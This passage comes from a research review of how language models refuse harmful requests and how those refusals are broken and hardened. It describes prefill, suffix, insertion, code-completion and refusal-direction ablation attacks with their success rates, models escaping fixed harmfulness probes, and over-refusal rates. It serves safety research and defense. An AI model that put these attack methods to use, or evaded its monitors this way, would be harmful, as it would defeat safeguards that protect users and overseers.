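Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes its refusal but the persona blocks it from being expressed. Ablating the persona at layer 20 restored refusals the most, to 96.8%, but this mostly undoes the addition in the same layer. Ablating it at layer 22 is more informative, because the model went back to refusing most requests even after two more layers had processed the persona. Neither refusal nor compliance was fixed at that depth. The effect was weaker in Qwen2.5-7B, where the persona cut refusals from 69.0% to 31.9%. In Llama, more than half of the replies under the persona were incoherent or only partly harmful, so the fall in refusals overstates how often the model gave real help.

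A different intervention on the same Llama model appears to show much earlier commitment. Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations between matched harmful and harmless requests at the end of the prompt. Up to layer 14, swapping in activations from the harmless request reduced the refusal signal. At layer 16 this no longer had a clear effect, although activations from the harmful request still raised the signal. By this measure, Llama's refusals become resistant to the swap around layer 15, while its compliance can still be changed. In OLMo-3, activations from the harmless request still reduced the refusal signal at the layer used for the equivalent test.

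These findings are compatible because they concern different interventions. By layer 16, changing the information about the request at the last token may no longer undo a refusal, but steering strongly along another direction at layer 20 can still override it.

### One site or many

Researchers can control refusal through one direction even when many components produce it. Each layer adds its output to the activations it receives, so small contributions from dozens of components can add up in the same direction. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found that the most important attention head accounted for 11.7% of the heads' measured contribution to refusal, the top ten for 45%, and the top 67 for 80%. The MLPs, the other main component of each layer, process each position separately and supplied 38% of what the whole network added at the token measured.

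*Minionese* (2026) describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found cones of directions that can control refusal. In a cone, if r₁ and r₂ both control refusal, so does any mixture a·r₁ + b·r₂ in which a and b are not negative. Arditi and colleagues' method picks one effective direction and does not rule out others.

Maskey and colleagues ablated a single direction in Llama-3.1-8B and cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. The same ablation caused a smaller drop in over-refusal, where the model wrongly refuses tasks such as translating or analysing a sensitive sentence. The activation changes that accompanied over-refusal depended on the task and took more dimensions to describe. A developer who weakens the general refusal direction to reduce over-refusal would therefore lose a larger share of proper refusals than of mistaken ones. Steering adapted to each task eliminated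 over-refusal in their tests and did less damage to proper refusals.

*EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that is harder to interpret. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding a refusal direction raised refusals of harmless requests from 17.2% to 24.0%, and steering through a subspace of several related features raised them to 32.8%. In Qwen3-8B, the single direction did no better than a random one, while the subspace did slightly better than both. But the subspace intervention also adds just one vector, obtained by projecting the original direction onto the subspace. It may have done better because the projection removed noise from a poorly estimated direction, rather than because refusal needs several directions.

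On balance, the evidence favors a distributed computation over a single site of decision. Many heads and layers contribute to refusal, and their contributions converge on a small number of directions at the template tokens. Anyone who can edit activations throughout the network can therefore remove refusal easily, even though no single layer determines it. This account may apply only to models that answer directly. *Beyond a Single Direction* reports that in reasoning models, steering at template tokens reversed at most 43% of refusals.

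The outcome can still vary even when the signal at the end of the prompt is reliable. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* uses a classifier to estimate, from the activations at the last prompt token, whether the model's greedy reply will be a refusal. When the estimate is confident, it is accurate enough to replace the check on the reply's opening words. The researchers also sampled ten replies at a temperature of 2.0 to each prompt that a model had refused greedily. At least one reply was a coherent non-refusal for 14.5% to 38.2% of these prompts, depending on the model. That temperature is well above ordinary settings, and refusals hold better at lower ones.

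## The prefilled reply: why a model continues what it did not choose

Safety-trained models seldom begin a harmful answer on their own, so their ordinary replies reveal little about what they would do halfway through one. Researchers can test this by prefilling the reply with a harmful opening. Qi and colleagues found that a few prefilled tokens were often enough for Llama-2-7B-Chat to complete the harmful answer. The evidence suggests that a model that continues has recognized that the request is harmful, rather than missed it, and that much of the effect comes from the way language models continue any text.

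### Autoregressive consistency

A language model tends to carry on in the manner of the text so far, which is how it keeps to a topic or a style. Lyu and colleagues call this tendency autoregressive consistency and define it for the base model. Take a harmful request x and a prewritten reply y, either a refusal or a harmful answer. The base model is consistent if, for any small number ε, there is a position t_c after which every next token satisfies

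P_base(yₜ₊₁ | x, y₁ … yₜ) > 1 − ε

Once the reply is long enough, the model assigns nearly all the probability to a single token at each step. It comes close to this with computer code, because the syntax leaves few choices.

Lyu and colleagues use the definition to explain why training on complete refusals changes mainly their first words. The model gives each token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Training pushes up the correct token's score with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. The push is 0.95 for a token at 0.05 and 0.01 for a token at 0.99. A base model rarely opens with a refusal but readily finishes one, so the opening words receive most of the correction.

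That leaves a possible side effect. All positions share the same parameters, so changing them to fix the first words could also disturb predictions further on. The second part of the argument limits this disturbance. When a model is nearly certain of the next token, small changes in the scores barely alter the probabilities. If C is the most that the scores can respond to a change in the parameters θ, then for every position after t_c

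‖∇_θ P(· | x, y₁ … yₜ)‖ < C√(2ε)

The factor √(2ε) is 0.14 when ε is 0.01 and 0.014 when ε is 0.0001. After a small update, the later predictions are still confident and close to the base model's, so the same reasoning applies to the next update. Repeating this reasoning gives the theorem that training changes the start of the reply and leaves the rest close to the base model. The proof covers both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. It also covers harmful answers, since the definition includes them, so past t_c the trained model continues a harmful answer much as the base model would.

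The argument assumes near-certainty, but the measurements support only a weaker version of that assumption. In the two base Llama models that Lyu and colleagues tested, confidence rose only to around 0.5 after the first few tokens. At 0.5, the push on the correct token is still 0.5, about half of what a very unlikely token would receive. The bound also becomes useless, because √(2ε) reaches 1 and the sensitivity it is meant to limit can never exceed 1.

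Lyu and colleagues acknowledge the gap. They point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where several wordings can express the same thing, so a model may be sure that it is refusing but unsure of the exact word. That is plausible, but the proof covers only single tokens. The theorem also caps the size of each update, and the cap shrinks as the number of updates grows, so it applies only to training that moves the parameters a limited distance overall. The argument gives a good reason to expect the model to learn less at later tokens than at early ones, but it does not show that the model learns almost nothing there.

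### Incomplete learning, an earlier explanation

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues proposed in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (November 2025) that the training signal weakens at later positions in a reply. An early token influences every later prediction, so the parameters behind it receive corrections from many parts of the training error. A late token contributes only to its own part of the error, and its signal has to pass through a longer context. On this account, safety training begins to change the whole reply but never finishes changing the later parts.

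The two explanations agree about ordinary refusal training but differ on a training example that turns from a harmful answer to a refusal many tokens in. By the reasoning of Lyu and colleagues, the turn should produce a large correction wherever it occurs, because the model gives it a low probability. If the training signal weakened with position, a late turn should produce a small correction. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on such examples, its predictions for later tokens changed markedly. This favors the explanation by predictability, though a weak signal repeated over many examples might also be enough. A fading signal is also hard to explain, because the network has the same number of layers at every position and each token has its own term in the training error.

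Bach and colleagues looked for unfinished learning by counting tokens that were more probable under the base model than under the chat model. They counted about 45 at the first few positions after a prefilled opening to a harmful request, and 35 from the fifteenth position onwards. For harmless requests the counts were 30 and 25. Most of these tokens were punctuation, formatting or common words.

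The counts are weak evidence. Probabilities add up to one, so training that makes some tokens more likely must make others less likely, and base-favored tokens will appear wherever training changed anything. They were most numerous at the start, where training changed the probabilities most. The comparison also paired a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model, and some differences between the two releases will be unrelated to safety.

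Their intervention is more informative. At each step of generation, they lowered the score of every base-favored token v by

α × [score_base(v) − score_chat(v)]

Amplifying the difference that chat training made cut the success rate of a four-token prefill from 47.5% to 0.2% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while scores on most tests of general ability moved by less than two points. Some effect of safety training must therefore have survived past the prefill, but it was too weak to change the outcome without amplification. The amplification was heavy, raising the KL divergence from the base model at the start of the reply from about 1.8 to 10. The method also requires running the base model alongside the chat model, and this result is for a short prefill.

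### The harm signal under a prefill

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) examined activations during the attack to test whether a prefilled model still represents a request as harmful. Kwon, an independent researcher, worked mostly with four open chat models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The smallest, Qwen2.5-1.5B, refused all 100 harmful requests in the test, but only three when its reply was prefilled with a short cooperative phrase.

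A probe for harmfulness, applied at the last token of the prompt, gave an average score of 0.975 to the harmful requests that the model went on to answer and 0.055 to harmless requests. As Kwon notes, the prefill comes after the prompt, so it could not have changed these scores. The high score for the harmful requests shows that the model's answers did not result from a failure to detect harm.

The harm signal still mattered when the prefill was weaker. With a noncommittal opening, the same model refused 41 requests and answered 29. In a random pair of one refused and one answered request, the refused one had the higher harm score between 63% and 72% of the time, depending on the layer. The effect is modest and the sample small, but the result suggests that a strong prefill outweighs the harm signal rather than disconnecting it from the model's reply.

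Kwon then tried to bring refusal back by adding the harm direction to the activations at different points in the prefilled reply. The test window covered the prefill and the next 18 tokens.

| Where Kwon added the harm direction | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| A single token at the onset | 9% |
| First half of the window | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Whole window | 41% |

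The first half had as much effect as the whole, and the second half had almost none. Some of the 42% reflects the disturbance alone, since random directions of the same size restored refusal in about 13% of cases in a separate test. The direction had to be added at the prefill's own positions. When Kwon added it only at tokens the model had generated, refusals stayed at 3% or below. The wording of the opening also made a large difference. The intervention restored refusal in 86% of cases after a one-word opening, but in at most 12% after a longer, more committal one.

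The "second half" begins only about seven tokens after the prefill, and an intervention there leaves the model few tokens in which to change course. The experiment therefore shows the prefill's effect only within the first couple of dozen tokens, not what would happen several paragraphs into an answer.

A fuller correction worked much better than the harm direction. Kwon took the model's average activations during normal refusals, subtracted its average activations while complying under a prefill, and added the difference at the early generated tokens. On requests not used to compute the difference, refusals rose from almost none to 74%, while a random change of the same size restored none. On harmless requests under the same prefill, refusals rose only from 12% to 18%. In Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, the method restored 69% of refusals. These results suggest that an intervention can restore refusal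 after a short prefill if it comes early and changes more than one direction.

Replacing the activations at the start of the reply with the average from harmful requests restored refusal every time, but so did a control that used activations from harmless requests. The restored refusals therefore don't show that the harm signal had returned. Interrupting the continuation was enough to make the model fall back on refusing.

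### Ordinary continuation

The model might continue the prefill because the prefill disables a check that safety training placed on its replies. Or the prefill might work as any opening does, by making a matching continuation likely.

Kwon tested this by blocking the first few generated tokens from attending to the prefill. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this raised refusals from 3% to 24% and cut the share of replies with harmful instructions from 51% to 18%. Neither removing an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt nor blocking attention to the prefill later in the reply changed either figure much.

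The decisive comparison was with the base version of the same model, which has had no safety training. The early block cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the matched control left it at 64%. In the base version of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the early block cut harmful content from 68% to 30%, while the control only lowered it to 66%. Evidently, a prefill can keep a model continuing a harmful reply even when the model has no trained safety mechanism to disable.

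Kwon concludes that the prefill's hold on the chat model, as on the base model, is mainly ordinary continuation, and that safety training determines what the model does when the hold breaks. The chat model fell back on refusing, while the base model's answer became incoherent. Safety training also added a small pull toward refusal. When the block lowered the probability of complying, the chat model shifted about eight times as large a share of the lost probability to refusal words as the base model did.

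The block left most of the compliance in place, so early attention can be only one of the ways a prefill works. Larger models behaved somewhat differently. Under the prefill, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen chat model still refused 24% of requests, and a 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model refused 15%. In that Qwen model, the block reduced harmful content but did not clearly restore refusal. Kwon counted refusals by matching stock phrases, but this seems to have made little difference, since 45 of the 48 non-refusals that Kwon examined more closely from the smallest model contained harmful material.

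If this interpretation is right, a prefilled model can answer a request without misjudging it. Ordinary text prediction is enough when nothing in the model's training makes a change of course likely at that point.

### Refusals that turn into compliance

A model's tendency to continue recent text should be able to overturn a refusal as well as sustain a harmful answer. Lyu and colleagues tested this by cutting refusals off at random points, adding a short stretch of a harmful answer, and letting the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B then produced harmful replies more than 75% of the time. Even ten inserted tokens had a large effect, and longer insertions generally had a larger one.

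The refusal before the insertion gave practically no protection, even though the models had produced, or appeared to have produced, the kind of opening that safety training aims for. In a copy of the Llama model with extra training on plain refusals, inserting 25 harmful tokens succeeded in 76.6% of cases inside a refusal and in 75.3% at the very start of a reply. With 100 tokens, the rates were 85.8% and 84.3%.

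Autoregressive consistency does not clearly predict this result, because when most of a reply is refusal, a consistent continuation could just as well return to refusing. The models instead followed the latest words. The formal definition describes ordinary refusals and ordinary harmful answers, not a refusal with a harmful passage spliced into it, so it does not settle whether the refusal or the harmful passage should prevail. The experiment also does not show that refusals are fragile without such an insertion, since even Qi and colleagues' base models nearly always stayed harmless after a five-word refusal. Overturning a refusal this way requires someone who can insert text partway through the model's reply, and Lyu and colleagues went on to train models to resist such insertions.

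Harmful fine-tuning can make a model start to refuse and then comply, even when no text is inserted into its reply. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on harmful programming examples. They sorted 110 harmful requests by the probability that the model would open its reply with a refusal, and checked how the replies ended.

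| Probability of opening with a refusal | Requests | Ended in harmful text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 68 | 52 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 32 | 22 |

Even when a refusal opening was almost certain, more than two-thirds of the replies turned harmful. The first group is too small for much of a comparison, and some first words may have been ambiguous, but that ambiguity could hardly explain all 83 of these replies. In this model, a high probability of refusal at the start poorly predicts how the reply will end, so the opening can no longer be the commitment point for most requests.

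The fine-tuning had not erased the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. In three models that Tian and colleagues trained on harmful examples, attacks succeeded on at least 96% of harmful cybersecurity requests. Yet new probes fitted to the late layers still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, scoring above 0.97 on a scale where chance is 0.5. As with the prefill, the models answered even though this information was available. Because the researchers trained separate probes for each version of the model, the results do not show that the information was in the same form as before.

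The team's defense follows from the table. During fine-tuning, it keeps the model's first-token probabilities close to those of the original and trains the model on complete refusals, using eight examples that the provider controls. Together, these measures lowered the attack success rate by an average of 72 percentage points compared with undefended fine-tuning. The combination worked better than either measure alone in all 15 pairings of model and test, so protecting the opening helped, but the rest of the refusal needed protection too. The defended models wrongly refused an average of 2.7% of harmless requests chosen to sound alarming.

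### The end of prefilling in Claude

Prefilling began as a convenience for developers. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide from the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, recommended it for producing JSON, skipping introductions and keeping the model in character during role-play.

Anthropic has since withdrawn the feature from its newer models. Its *Claude Platform release notes* for February 5, 2026 announce Claude Opus 4.6 and state that it does not support prefilled replies. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* extends this to all models from Claude 4.6 onwards. If a request ends with a partly written reply, the service returns an error. Anthropic says models are now capable enough, and follow instructions well enough, for most tasks that used prefilling to work without it. For developers who want JSON, it suggests a feature that holds the output to a fixed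 format. For those who used a prefill to get round unnecessary refusals, it recommends a clear request, because newer models are better at judging when to refuse.

To resume an interrupted reply, developers used to put the unfinished text in the model's turn. Anthropic now tells them to quote the end of that text in a new user message and ask the model to continue. The model then starts from a new assistant header and generates its own first words, so it has another opportunity to refuse.

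The restriction applies only to the last turn. Developers can still place assistant messages earlier in a conversation, including messages the model never wrote, and models older than Claude 4.6 still accept prefills. As a side effect, outside researchers can no longer run the standard prefill test on the newer Claude models through Anthropic's service.

No company can impose such a rule on an open-weight model, because anyone who runs the model on their own computer controls the entire sequence of tokens, including the template and the start of the reply. Resistance in these models therefore has to come from training, and Struppek and colleagues found every one they tested vulnerable.

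### When a model notices the inserted text

Researchers use prefills in place of text that a model might have written itself. This works only if the model treats the two alike, which some models do not always do. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "prefill awareness" for a model's ability to distinguish inserted or edited text from its own. The UK AI Security Institute published a study of this ability.

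Researchers gave models choices between two options and kept the questions on which a model consistently chose the same one. They then used three methods to prefill replies with text that took the opposite side. When asked whether the text was its own, Claude Opus 4.5 identified only 9% to 35% of these prefills as foreign, depending on the method, but it never flagged text that nobody had tampered with.

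A model's ability to detect a prefilled reply depends partly on being told to look for one. In the 2026 experiment in *From Simulation to Enaction*, for example, researchers told Llama-3.1-70B that there was a 50% chance they had written the start of its reply, suggested signs to look for, and required it to judge whether they had. An ordinary user's request contains no such warning.

Wang and colleagues found that models often drifted back towards their usual answer without mentioning that the opening had been inserted. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether a model flagged the prefill, while a conflict with its preferences mainly affected whether it reverted. A model can therefore depart from an opening because the content conflicts with what it would normally choose, even when the style is familiar.

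This complicates the use of prefills as a safety test. A model that breaks off a prefilled harmful answer and refuses may have a general ability to abandon harmful answers, or it may have responded to signs that the text was not its own. In the second case, it might carry on with a harmful answer that it had started itself. Wang and colleagues did not measure how much this would skew a safety test, because their main test studied preferences rather than refusals. They did find that models sometimes disowned inserted turns in more realistic tests, such as records of software work, and that the rate depended heavily on the dataset, whether the task had succeeded, and hidden formatting quirks.

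Researchers could reduce the problem by collecting harmful openings that the model itself produced, for example under repeated sampling, and restarting it from those, so that the style would match. But a well-trained model produces few such openings, and they would come from the requests it already refused least reliably.

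## Training a model to refuse partway through an answer

Recovery training gives a model practice in changing course, which ordinary safety training does not. Each training example begins with part of a harmful answer, then switches to a refusal.

### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues assembled 256 triplets, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Each time a triplet came up in training, they kept only the first k tokens of the harmful answer and put the refusal right after them. Half the time k was 0, which left an ordinary refusal. Otherwise k was a random number from 1 to 100. In one pass over the data, about 128 examples contained some harmful text and each length came up about once, so the model could not memorize a place to stop.

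They trained the model to minimize the average of

L = 0.2 × [−log P(r | x, h₁ … hₖ)] + 0.8 × [−log P(y′ | x′)]

The first term trains the model to produce only the refusal, with the harmful tokens serving as context. In the second term, x′ is a harmless instruction from the public Alpaca dataset and y′ is the model's reply to it before this training. Training on these pairs preserves the model's ordinary behavior. Meta has not released its safety training pipeline, so the team added this training to the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat instead of starting from the base model.

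| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 5-token prefill | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40-token prefill | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimized suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The training made the model slightly less useful. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's replies with those of an older OpenAI model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

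To learn to turn from harmful text to refusal, the model has to be trained on recovery examples, which contain that turn. Extra training on plain refusals does not explain the change. When Lyu and colleagues gave the same Llama model more of that training, a 50-token prefill still succeeded 80.4% of the time, compared with 9.0% with recovery examples.

Suffix attacks kept more of their effectiveness than prefill attacks did, perhaps because the suffix stays in the prompt and can keep weakening refusal at every later token. Harmful fine-tuning also still made the model unsafe, though often less so than before.

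In these examples the refusal cuts in mid-list with no transition, and Qi and colleagues call the text synthetic and incoherent. A model might therefore learn to react to the splice rather than to the harm. The result for varied sampling is some evidence against this, because there the model writes the whole reply, with no splice. The evidence is not conclusive, since half of the training examples were ordinary refusals, which may have made the model more likely to refuse from the start.

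Recovery also leaves the harmful beginning in place, unless the system can discard text already written.

### A chance to stop at every token

Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, also started from the observation that refusals usually come at the start of a reply. They sent 800 attack prompts to Llama-3-70B-Instruct and found a refusal word in the first five tokens of 441 replies and later in only two.

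A recovery example teaches one turn, at one cut. Their method, decoupled refusal training, keeps that turn and adds a second term that covers every position in the harmful answer:

L = −log P(r | x, h₁ … hₖ) − Σₜ log P("sorry" | x, h₁ … hₜ₋₁)

A 200-token harmful answer thus trains the model to start an apology at 200 different points. Small changes in the chance of breaking off at each token add up. If a model had a 1% chance of breaking off at each token, independently of the others, 67% of harmful answers would get through their first 40 tokens. With a 5% chance, only 13% would.

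Yuan and colleagues trained the base Llama 3 70B model on 3,000 harmful requests and 60,000 ordinary examples. Six attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time on average, compared with 70.6% for the same model after ordinary safety training, and the average helpfulness score was almost the same. Two of the attacks show what the extra term contributed. One hides a request inside a program for the model to complete, so the harmful content appears only partway through the code. The other removes the chat template and presents the request as plain text to continue.

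| Safety training of Llama 3 70B | Code completion | No chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 86.0% | 95.0% |
| With harmful openings | 88.0% | 25.0% |
| With "sorry" at every position | 28.0% | 5.0% |
| With both | 21.5% | 4.0% |

Training on harmful openings gave no protection against the code attack. This is the best evidence that the objection about unnatural text has some merit. A model can learn to stop partway through a harmful passage in prose but fail to stop when it reaches harmful content in another way. Adding the term for every position fixed most of this weakness. With it, 22.3% of the model's replies had a refusal word after the thirtieth token. In nearly all cases, the fully trained model stopped before giving any harmful steps.

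The chance of stopping also compounds over harmless answers, so a chance of just 0.1% per token would interrupt 39% of harmless answers 500 tokens long. Over-refusal rose sharply, from 18.8% to 64.0%, on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound alarming. Adding 200 XSTest questions to the training data brought it down to 18.0% but raised the average attack success rate to 13.2%. This fix needed little data, but the team tested it on the remaining questions from the same set, so it may work less well on other kinds of borderline questions.

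Xu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Course-Correction*, used preferences instead of fixed examples. They first prefilled the start of a harmful answer in ten existing models to test whether the models would change course, and some did much better than others. They then generated 750,000 pairs of replies for preference training, in which the preferred reply was the one that corrected course sooner. These pairs can teach a model that turning back sooner is better, which recovery examples don't show because the refusal simply follows wherever the harmful answer was cut.

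### Harmful text inside a refusal

Lyu and colleagues, who had shown that a harmful passage inserted into a refusal could overturn it, went on to train against such insertions. For each triplet they took the first 50 tokens of the harmful answer and tried them at 32 random places in the refusal. They scored each place by how strongly the current model preferred to carry on with the harm:

Φ = (average log-probability of the next harmful tokens) − (average log-probability of the likeliest refusal)

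For the second part, they compared four short refusals and used the one the model found most probable. If the harmful continuation had an average log-probability of −1 per token and the most probable refusal had −3, Φ would be 2. They picked the point in the answer with the highest Φ and trained the model to produce the refusal from there. As the model improves, the search keeps finding the remaining weak spots.

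| Extra training of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Insertion, 50 tokens | Insertion, 100 tokens | Prefill, 50 tokens | Prefill, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 80.4% | 85.8% | 80.4% | 84.3% |
| Recovery from prefills | 22.3% | 34.3% | 9.0% | 20.9% |
| Recovery from worst insertions | 3.4% | 5.9% | 11.0% | 21.2% |

Training on prefills carried over only partly to insertions, while training on insertions carried over almost completely to prefills in this model. In Gemma-2-9B, however, insertion training did somewhat worse than prefill training on a 50-token prefill, at 18.1% against 13.5%.

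The table also shows that recovery training protects less well against harmful openings longer than those used in training. Both kinds of recovery training used 50 harmful tokens, and attacks succeeded roughly twice as often when the reply began with 100 harmful tokens instead of 50. Qi and colleagues could not have observed this because they tested prefills of up to 40 tokens on a model trained with up to 100. In the tests by Lyu and colleagues, the attack success rate was still rising at 100 tokens, the longest opening they tried, which is one reason to check an answer while the model is writing it.

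The model trained on insertions resisted 100 harmful tokens far better when they appeared in the middle of a refusal than when they began the reply, so distance from the start of the reply does not seem to be the problem, at least for this model. It had probably learned to return to an earlier refusal, and a prefill gives it none to return to. Without this training, the refusal before the insertion had offered practically no protection.

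Lyu and colleagues also report that suffix attacks succeeded 34.5% of the time on the original model and 2.5% of the time on the insertion-trained model. They compared only these two models in this test, so ordinary recovery training might account for much of the gain.

### Refusing with the refusal direction removed

Each method so far changes the text that the model learns from. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, September 2025) introduced one that also alters the model's activations during training. Many jailbreaks weaken the refusal direction, so the team removed that direction and trained the model to refuse without it.

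They computed the direction r once, before training. For each example they switched every layer l on or off at random, and within the chosen layers they did the same for every token position t:

h becomes h − Qₗ Mₗ,ₜ (r·h) r

Q and M are each 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise 0, so the ablation removes the direction at about a quarter of all combinations of layer and position. Because these locations are random, the model has to rebuild the refusal from whatever is left. The team combined this with recovery examples that began with 20 to 25 harmful tokens.

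| Extra training of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Prefill | Refusal direction ablated | Code completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 92.5% | 87.1% |
| Plain refusals | 82.7% | 83.5% | 58.8% |
| Recovery examples | 3.0% | 77.7% | 46.7% |
| Random ablation | 83.7% | 0.0% | 5.2% |
| Random ablation and recovery examples | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The third and fourth rows indicate that resisting an intervention on the text and resisting one on the activations are different skills, and each needed its own training. A model can learn to stop partway through harmful text and refuse while still depending on one direction in its activations to do so. It can also learn to refuse without that direction and still continue from a short harmful opening.

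The combined method worked less well on some models. The code attack still succeeded 73.5% of the time against a Mistral model, and ablation succeeded 36.9% of the time against Llama 2. Over-refusal also rose with more ablation, from 20.0% with none to 28.5% at the chosen setting and 49.5% when the team ablated the direction everywhere.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, took the idea further in February 2026. Their title borrows a term from engineering: a fail-closed system denies access when part of it breaks. They argue that current models fail open, since removing one direction is enough to disable refusal. Ablating a single known direction during training may only harden the model at that one point, so they repeated the process:

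1. Search for a direction that controls refusal in the current model.
2. Ablate it together with all the directions from earlier rounds.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests under that ablation, and to stay close to its original predictions on harmless ones without it.

After ten rounds, Coalson and Hong removed all ten directions from Llama-3-8B at once, and the model gave harmful answers to only 1% of requests. In a version of the method that ablated only the newest direction in each round, the figure was 97%. This is strong evidence that the full method builds redundancy. It is less clear what the redundancy consists of, because the last five directions were barely active on harmful prompts. Coalson and Hong suspect that later rounds pushed refusal into forms that a single direction cannot describe.

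Across five models and six prompt-based attacks, the new method's average attack success rate was 1.6%, compared with 11.1% for recovery training. Much of that difference comes from Gemma-2-9B, where recovery training hardly worked. Without that model, the averages are about 0.9% and 4.0%. Models trained with the new method also answered 88.5% of harmless prompts on average, more than with any of the four other defenses in the comparison. When an attacker could try up to 7,200 random variations of each request, attacks on Llama 2 succeeded for 14% of requests with the new method and 58% with recovery training.

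The method was less consistent against prefills. It cut their average success rate across the five models from 49.6% to 21.7%, but in Llama-3-8B the rate remained between 83.5% and 87.5%. Coalson and Hong concede that some models may still need training on prefills. This agrees with the fourth row of the table above, since having ten ways to refuse is little help after a cooperative opening if the model has never been trained to use them there.

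The two papers disagree about how well recovery training withstands ablation. Xie and colleagues found that ablation defeated their recovery-trained Llama 3 in 77.7% of cases. Coalson and Hong trained the same model on recovery examples and applied the same kind of ablation, which succeeded in only 2.0% of cases. The difference may come from over-refusal, because a model that refuses most requests that sound alarming will look robust to almost any attack. Coalson and Hong's model answered only 26% of the harmless XSTest prompts, down from 98% before training, whereas Xie and colleagues had mixed borderline harmless requests into their training data.

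### Breaking off without refusing

A harmful answer can also fail without turning into a refusal. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained models so that the internal states behind harmful text stop working. For harmful text, the training error is

max(0, cos(h_original, h_new))

which compares the activations of the original model with those of the model in training. It starts at 1, when the two are identical, and reaches 0 when they are perpendicular. For harmless text, a different term penalizes any change at all. Nothing in either term tells the model what to write instead.

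For Llama 3, the team removed the harmful requests from the training data and kept only the harmful answers, because the model's existing tendency to refuse those requests would have interfered with the training. The breaker therefore responds to what the model is writing, regardless of the prompt. The success rate of prefill attacks fell from 84.9% to 3.3%, and the average across ten tests, including one without an attack, fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. The model's score on a conversation benchmark hardly changed.

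Xie and colleagues object that circuit breakers produce gibberish when a user needs a clear refusal. They also report that Llama 3's mathematics score fell from 75.4% to 42.8%. That figure looks like a copying error, because it and the general knowledge score next to it are identical to those they give for Mistral.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), published in September 2026, takes its training signal from probes. The researchers started with two models that complied with harmful requests, a Llama 3 from which someone had removed the refusal direction and an early Mistral that had never learned to refuse. The models wrote their own replies, and at every token K probes each gave a score z, positive for harmful. The penalty was

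Σₖ max(0, 1 + zₖ)

so a score of 0.5 cost 1.5 and a score below −1 cost nothing. With fixed probes, the models soon escaped the penalty and stayed harmful. Their activations had moved across the probes' boundary, but the replies had not improved. When the researchers kept updating the probes to follow the model, harmfulness did fall, including under prefills.

Explicit refusals still made up at most 1% of the models' replies to harmful requests at the selected checkpoints. Many of the other replies were garbled, especially Mistral's. Others redirected the request or appeared to fulfil it without giving anything usable. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model said that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. A probe for harmfulness only identifies what to avoid, and refusing is just one of many ways to avoid it. This kind of training doesn't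 always garble replies, since the same method applied to dishonesty in a Qwen model left them coherent.

The usual measurements don't suit these replies well. A test that searches for refusal phrases would count the fajita recipe as a failure, while a judge looking for harmful content would count it as a success. The commitment point is also hard to apply, because its definition requires a reply to end in either refusal or compliance. Users can't easily tell a garbled reply from a malfunction, and someone who triggers one with a harmless request gets no hint that rephrasing might help.

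One advantage of having no conventional refusal is that an attacker cannot remove it. Applying a tool that strips out refusal directions changed the probe-trained models' harmfulness scores by between −0.03 and +0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised the standard Llama 3's score from 0.09 to 0.76.

Attackers can adapt to a defense once they know about it, and few of these tests allowed for that. Coalson and Hong did rerun three automated attacks against each defended model instead of reusing prompts that had worked on the original. Yuan and colleagues tried a prefill that began with an apology and then promised the answer anyway. Their model resisted it, but they tried only one such prefill, written by hand. Xie and colleagues got past circuit breakers in Llama 3 by ablating the refusal direction they had computed from the original model. This attack succeeded 48.0% of the time, compared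 with 1.2% when they ablated the circuit-broken model's own refusal direction. The probe study did not tailor its attacks to the defense, and it notes that earlier attacks optimized against defenses of this kind have got past them.

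## The reset token: discarding an answer and starting again

Recovery training teaches a model to break off a harmful answer, but the user still receives whatever came before the refusal. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University trained models to withdraw that part too. In their technique, called backtracking, the model uses a special token to mark part of its reply as withdrawn, then writes a replacement. The researchers suspected that judging the first words of an answer is easier for a model than predicting from the request alone whether the answer will be harmful.

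### What happens at a reset

The model adds the reset token to the sequence and keeps writing, and nothing inside the model changes. When the reply is complete, the software that serves the model checks it for a reset token. If it finds one, it deletes the token and everything before it in the reply. In one example, a user asks for a manifesto urging workers to violence. The model writes "Sure," and the reset token, then asks the user to explain the goal in a non-violent way. The software deletes "Sure," and the token, so the user sees only the question.

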